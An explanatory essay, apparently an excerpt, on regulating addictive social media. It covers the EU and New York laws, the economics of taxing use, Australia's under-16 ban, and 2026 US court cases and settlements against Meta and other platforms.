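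Some laws change the feed itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires companies to explain how their algorithms work and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, so users still decide which feed to see. Allcott and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 finding by the European Commission that TikTok's addictive design breaches the act. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent, so it relies on the parent's judgement instead of the child's.

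Anyone who wants to ban addictive features has to distinguish them from good ones. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. By this definition, autoplay might be addictive and a better search box might not be, though both could increase the time people spend on a product. Regulators would therefore need evidence about what users choose in advance, as well as usage figures.

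### Why a tax has mixed effects

A tax on social media could be meant to reduce the harm that people do to their future selves. In the phone experiment, a charge of $1.09 an hour would have roughly cancelled the effect of temptation. But Owen, who is content with his four hours, would also have to pay.

A tax could also be intended to correct for the harm that users do to other people. This is straightforward for pollution, since every extra tonne does harm. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that social media is more complicated, because a tax that drives some users away helps non-users but makes the platform less useful to those who stay. Those who leave could end up better or worse off.

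Suppose each student who quits an app benefits every existing non-user by 50 cents and costs every remaining user 20 cents. A tax makes ten students quit on each of two 100-student campuses. The table leaves out the tax revenue and the effects on the ten who quit.

| | 80 users, 20 non-users at first | 50 users, 50 non-users at first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to existing non-users | 20 × 10 × $0.50 = $100 | 50 × 10 × $0.50 = $250 |
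| Loss to remaining users | 70 × 10 × $0.20 = $140 | 40 × 10 × $0.20 = $80 |
| Net effect | −$40 | +$170 |

The same tax does harm when almost everyone uses the app but helps when half the students already stay off it. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that a tax high enough to make every user in their campus experiment quit would leave those students better off on average. They don't recommend such a tax, because many people value the platforms. They think a smaller tax could help by leaving a platform mainly to people who really like it, but say that setting the rate would require much better evidence about the general population.

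Companies might also weaken a tax by making it hard for users to notice or by reimbursing them. Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts has proposed the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, which would tax the companies and spend the money on education and wellness programmes. Users would have no new reason to scroll less unless the companies passed the tax on to them.

### Making it easier to stay off

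Bursztyn and colleagues see a stronger case for curbing features that attract users mainly by making non-users worse off. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from reading full threads. Notifications can also steer people towards whatever they would most hate to miss.

In the campus experiment, the average TikTok user was $24 worse off than if no students used the app, but would have been $79 worse off as the only student without it. Suppose a rule let people follow their friends' posts without an account, and this reduced the $79 to $20. The average user would then be $4 better off leaving. Students who love TikTok could keep it, though they might miss those who left. A tax would instead push people out by making the app less attractive, and everyone who stayed would pay it.

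The experiment didn't test any particular feature, so it is uncertain how much such rules could achieve. People who stay off a platform mainly miss what their friends are saying to each other, which regulators can't ban. Bursztyn and colleagues also admit that regulating algorithms in this way would be difficult.

People can also agree to stay off together. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined.

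Some of the researchers behind the campus experiment have founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other businesses to encourage groups to take breaks from social media together. They stand to profit if people want collective breaks, and they disclose this interest. They say it is an open question whether many people will use such services.

### Age limits

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The rule gives little weight to what children want, on the grounds that they may form habits more easily and be less aware of their lack of self-control. It also overrides parents who would have allowed an account.

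The Australian government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance, though imperfectly, because a child can have several accounts or open a new one. To find out whether the children are better off, researchers would have to measure how they feel and sleep, what they do instead of using the platforms, and which friends they have lost touch with.

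Most of a child's friends are supposed to leave at the same time under the ban, so it could show whether the fear of missing out keeps teenagers on these apps, which the Facebook trials couldn't. If it does, teenagers should mind the ban much less than they would mind leaving alone.

Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear whether no use is better for young people than unregulated use. Some teenagers find people like themselves online whom they can't find nearby, and a ban may push others towards less regulated sites. Restrictions on phones in schools interfere less because they apply only during the school day. The case for them also depends less on a theory of welfare, because a phone can distract pupils from a lesson whether or not it makes them happy. At least 37 US states had adopted such restrictions by May 2026.

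### The K.G.M. verdict

Courts have instead asked whether a company's design injured someone. The first social media addiction case to reach trial concerned a 20-year-old woman, identified as K.G.M., who said she became addicted as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too.

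The jury did not have to decide whether K.G.M. had enjoyed the apps more than she suffered from them. Under the FDA's old method for cigarettes, an official would have estimated her enjoyment and subtracted it from the harm. A negligence case is more like a food poisoning claim against a restaurant, which can't defend itself by showing that the customer enjoyed the meal.

For the same reason, the verdict doesn't show that the average user is worse off. A product can seriously injure a few people while modestly benefiting most others, and the small average effects in the Facebook trials are compatible with that. Lawsuits also don't address small losses that millions of people share, because nobody will sue over 22 cents a day of wasted time, the average loss in the phone experiment.

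Liability could still lead companies to give more weight to the harm their designs cause, as Allcott and colleagues suggest. But companies that can't tell which features a jury will blame may also remove features that people would have chosen for themselves.

Thousands of similar cases are pending, and the companies have settled most of those that came close to trial. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, began in late October. Meta settled with both teenagers, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining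 defendant, settled on 2 November.

### The states' settlement with Meta

A much larger trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, on behalf of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The first accusation is about injury and the second is about informed choice, since families can't make a sensible decision about a product if its maker conceals the risks.

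Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, and the judge quickly approved the deal. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta's own figure is about $18 billion over ten years. The company also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, with most of the changes lasting ten years.

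| Change for under-18s | Starting position |
|---|---|
| Limit of two hours a day across both apps | On, and teenagers need a parent's permission to turn it off |
| No access from midnight to 6 am | On |
| Most notifications muted from 8 am to 3 pm | On |
| Numbers of likes hidden | On |
| Feed without personalised recommendations | Off, but a teenager can choose it or a parent can require it |
| Autoplay disabled | Off, but a teenager can choose it or a parent can require it |

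The agreement gives parents more say than teenagers over how much time teenagers spend on the apps, but leaves it mostly to teenagers to protect themselves from the features that may make it hard to stop. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), calls the optional feed a missed opportunity because few users change their default settings. Meta's internal data on hidden likes support her point. She would rather let users build their own feeds from topics and people they pick.

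Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, also thinks that limiting time is not enough. In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), he compares the limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. The comparison holds only if every hour does harm. If the first hour on Instagram is mostly pleasant chat and the fourth is mostly compulsion, a limit removes the worst part.

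Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block, so a teenager who has used up her two hours can still talk to her friends, which should make the limit less isolating. About $5.3 billion of the payment also depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and paying a matching sum. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app simply move to another. This fits the 2020 trial, where people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. The condition would also stop Meta's rivals from gaining those teenagers' attention.

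### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta separately and won twice. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set a $375 million penalty. In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) reports that he also imposed, for five years, monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications.

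The judge compared Meta to a factory whose machinery pollutes as a by-product, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. On this view, harm to the public is what matters, and customers' enjoyment of the factory's goods doesn't excuse it.

He nevertheless refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought orders about algorithms would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* adds that he left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators or the executive, because the whole industry uses them and restricting Meta alone could unreasonably harm its ability to compete. A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge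 imposed on Meta in October concerns privacy and hate speech, not addiction.

### Disputes over addiction and free speech

The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and say they have acted to make them safer. Meta responded to the K.G.M. verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a reasonable caution against blaming Instagram for a national trend, but a weaker answer to the jury's finding that the platforms were a substantial cause of one person's harm, since an injury can have several causes.

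Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on an idea, social media addiction, that experts reject. Psychiatrists' manuals don't list it, but people can lose control of a habit and suffer for it without having a recognised disorder. The harder question for a court is how much of the harm came from the design rather than from everything else in a child's life.

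Techdirt also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers have got around Section 230 by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. This objection is most persuasive for ranking, because deciding which post comes first resembles choosing a newspaper's front page. It is less persuasive for midnight notifications and autoplaying videos, because a company could change those without removing or reordering users' posts.

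Kosseff (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* that the settlement contains restrictions on speech that the states could not have imposed directly. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that age checks will make Meta collect more data about all its users, and that limits on sexual content could lead to censorship of material about reproductive health or LGBTQ+ identity. She said that because Meta agreed to the terms, it isn't clear whether users who lose access to such material can challenge them in court.
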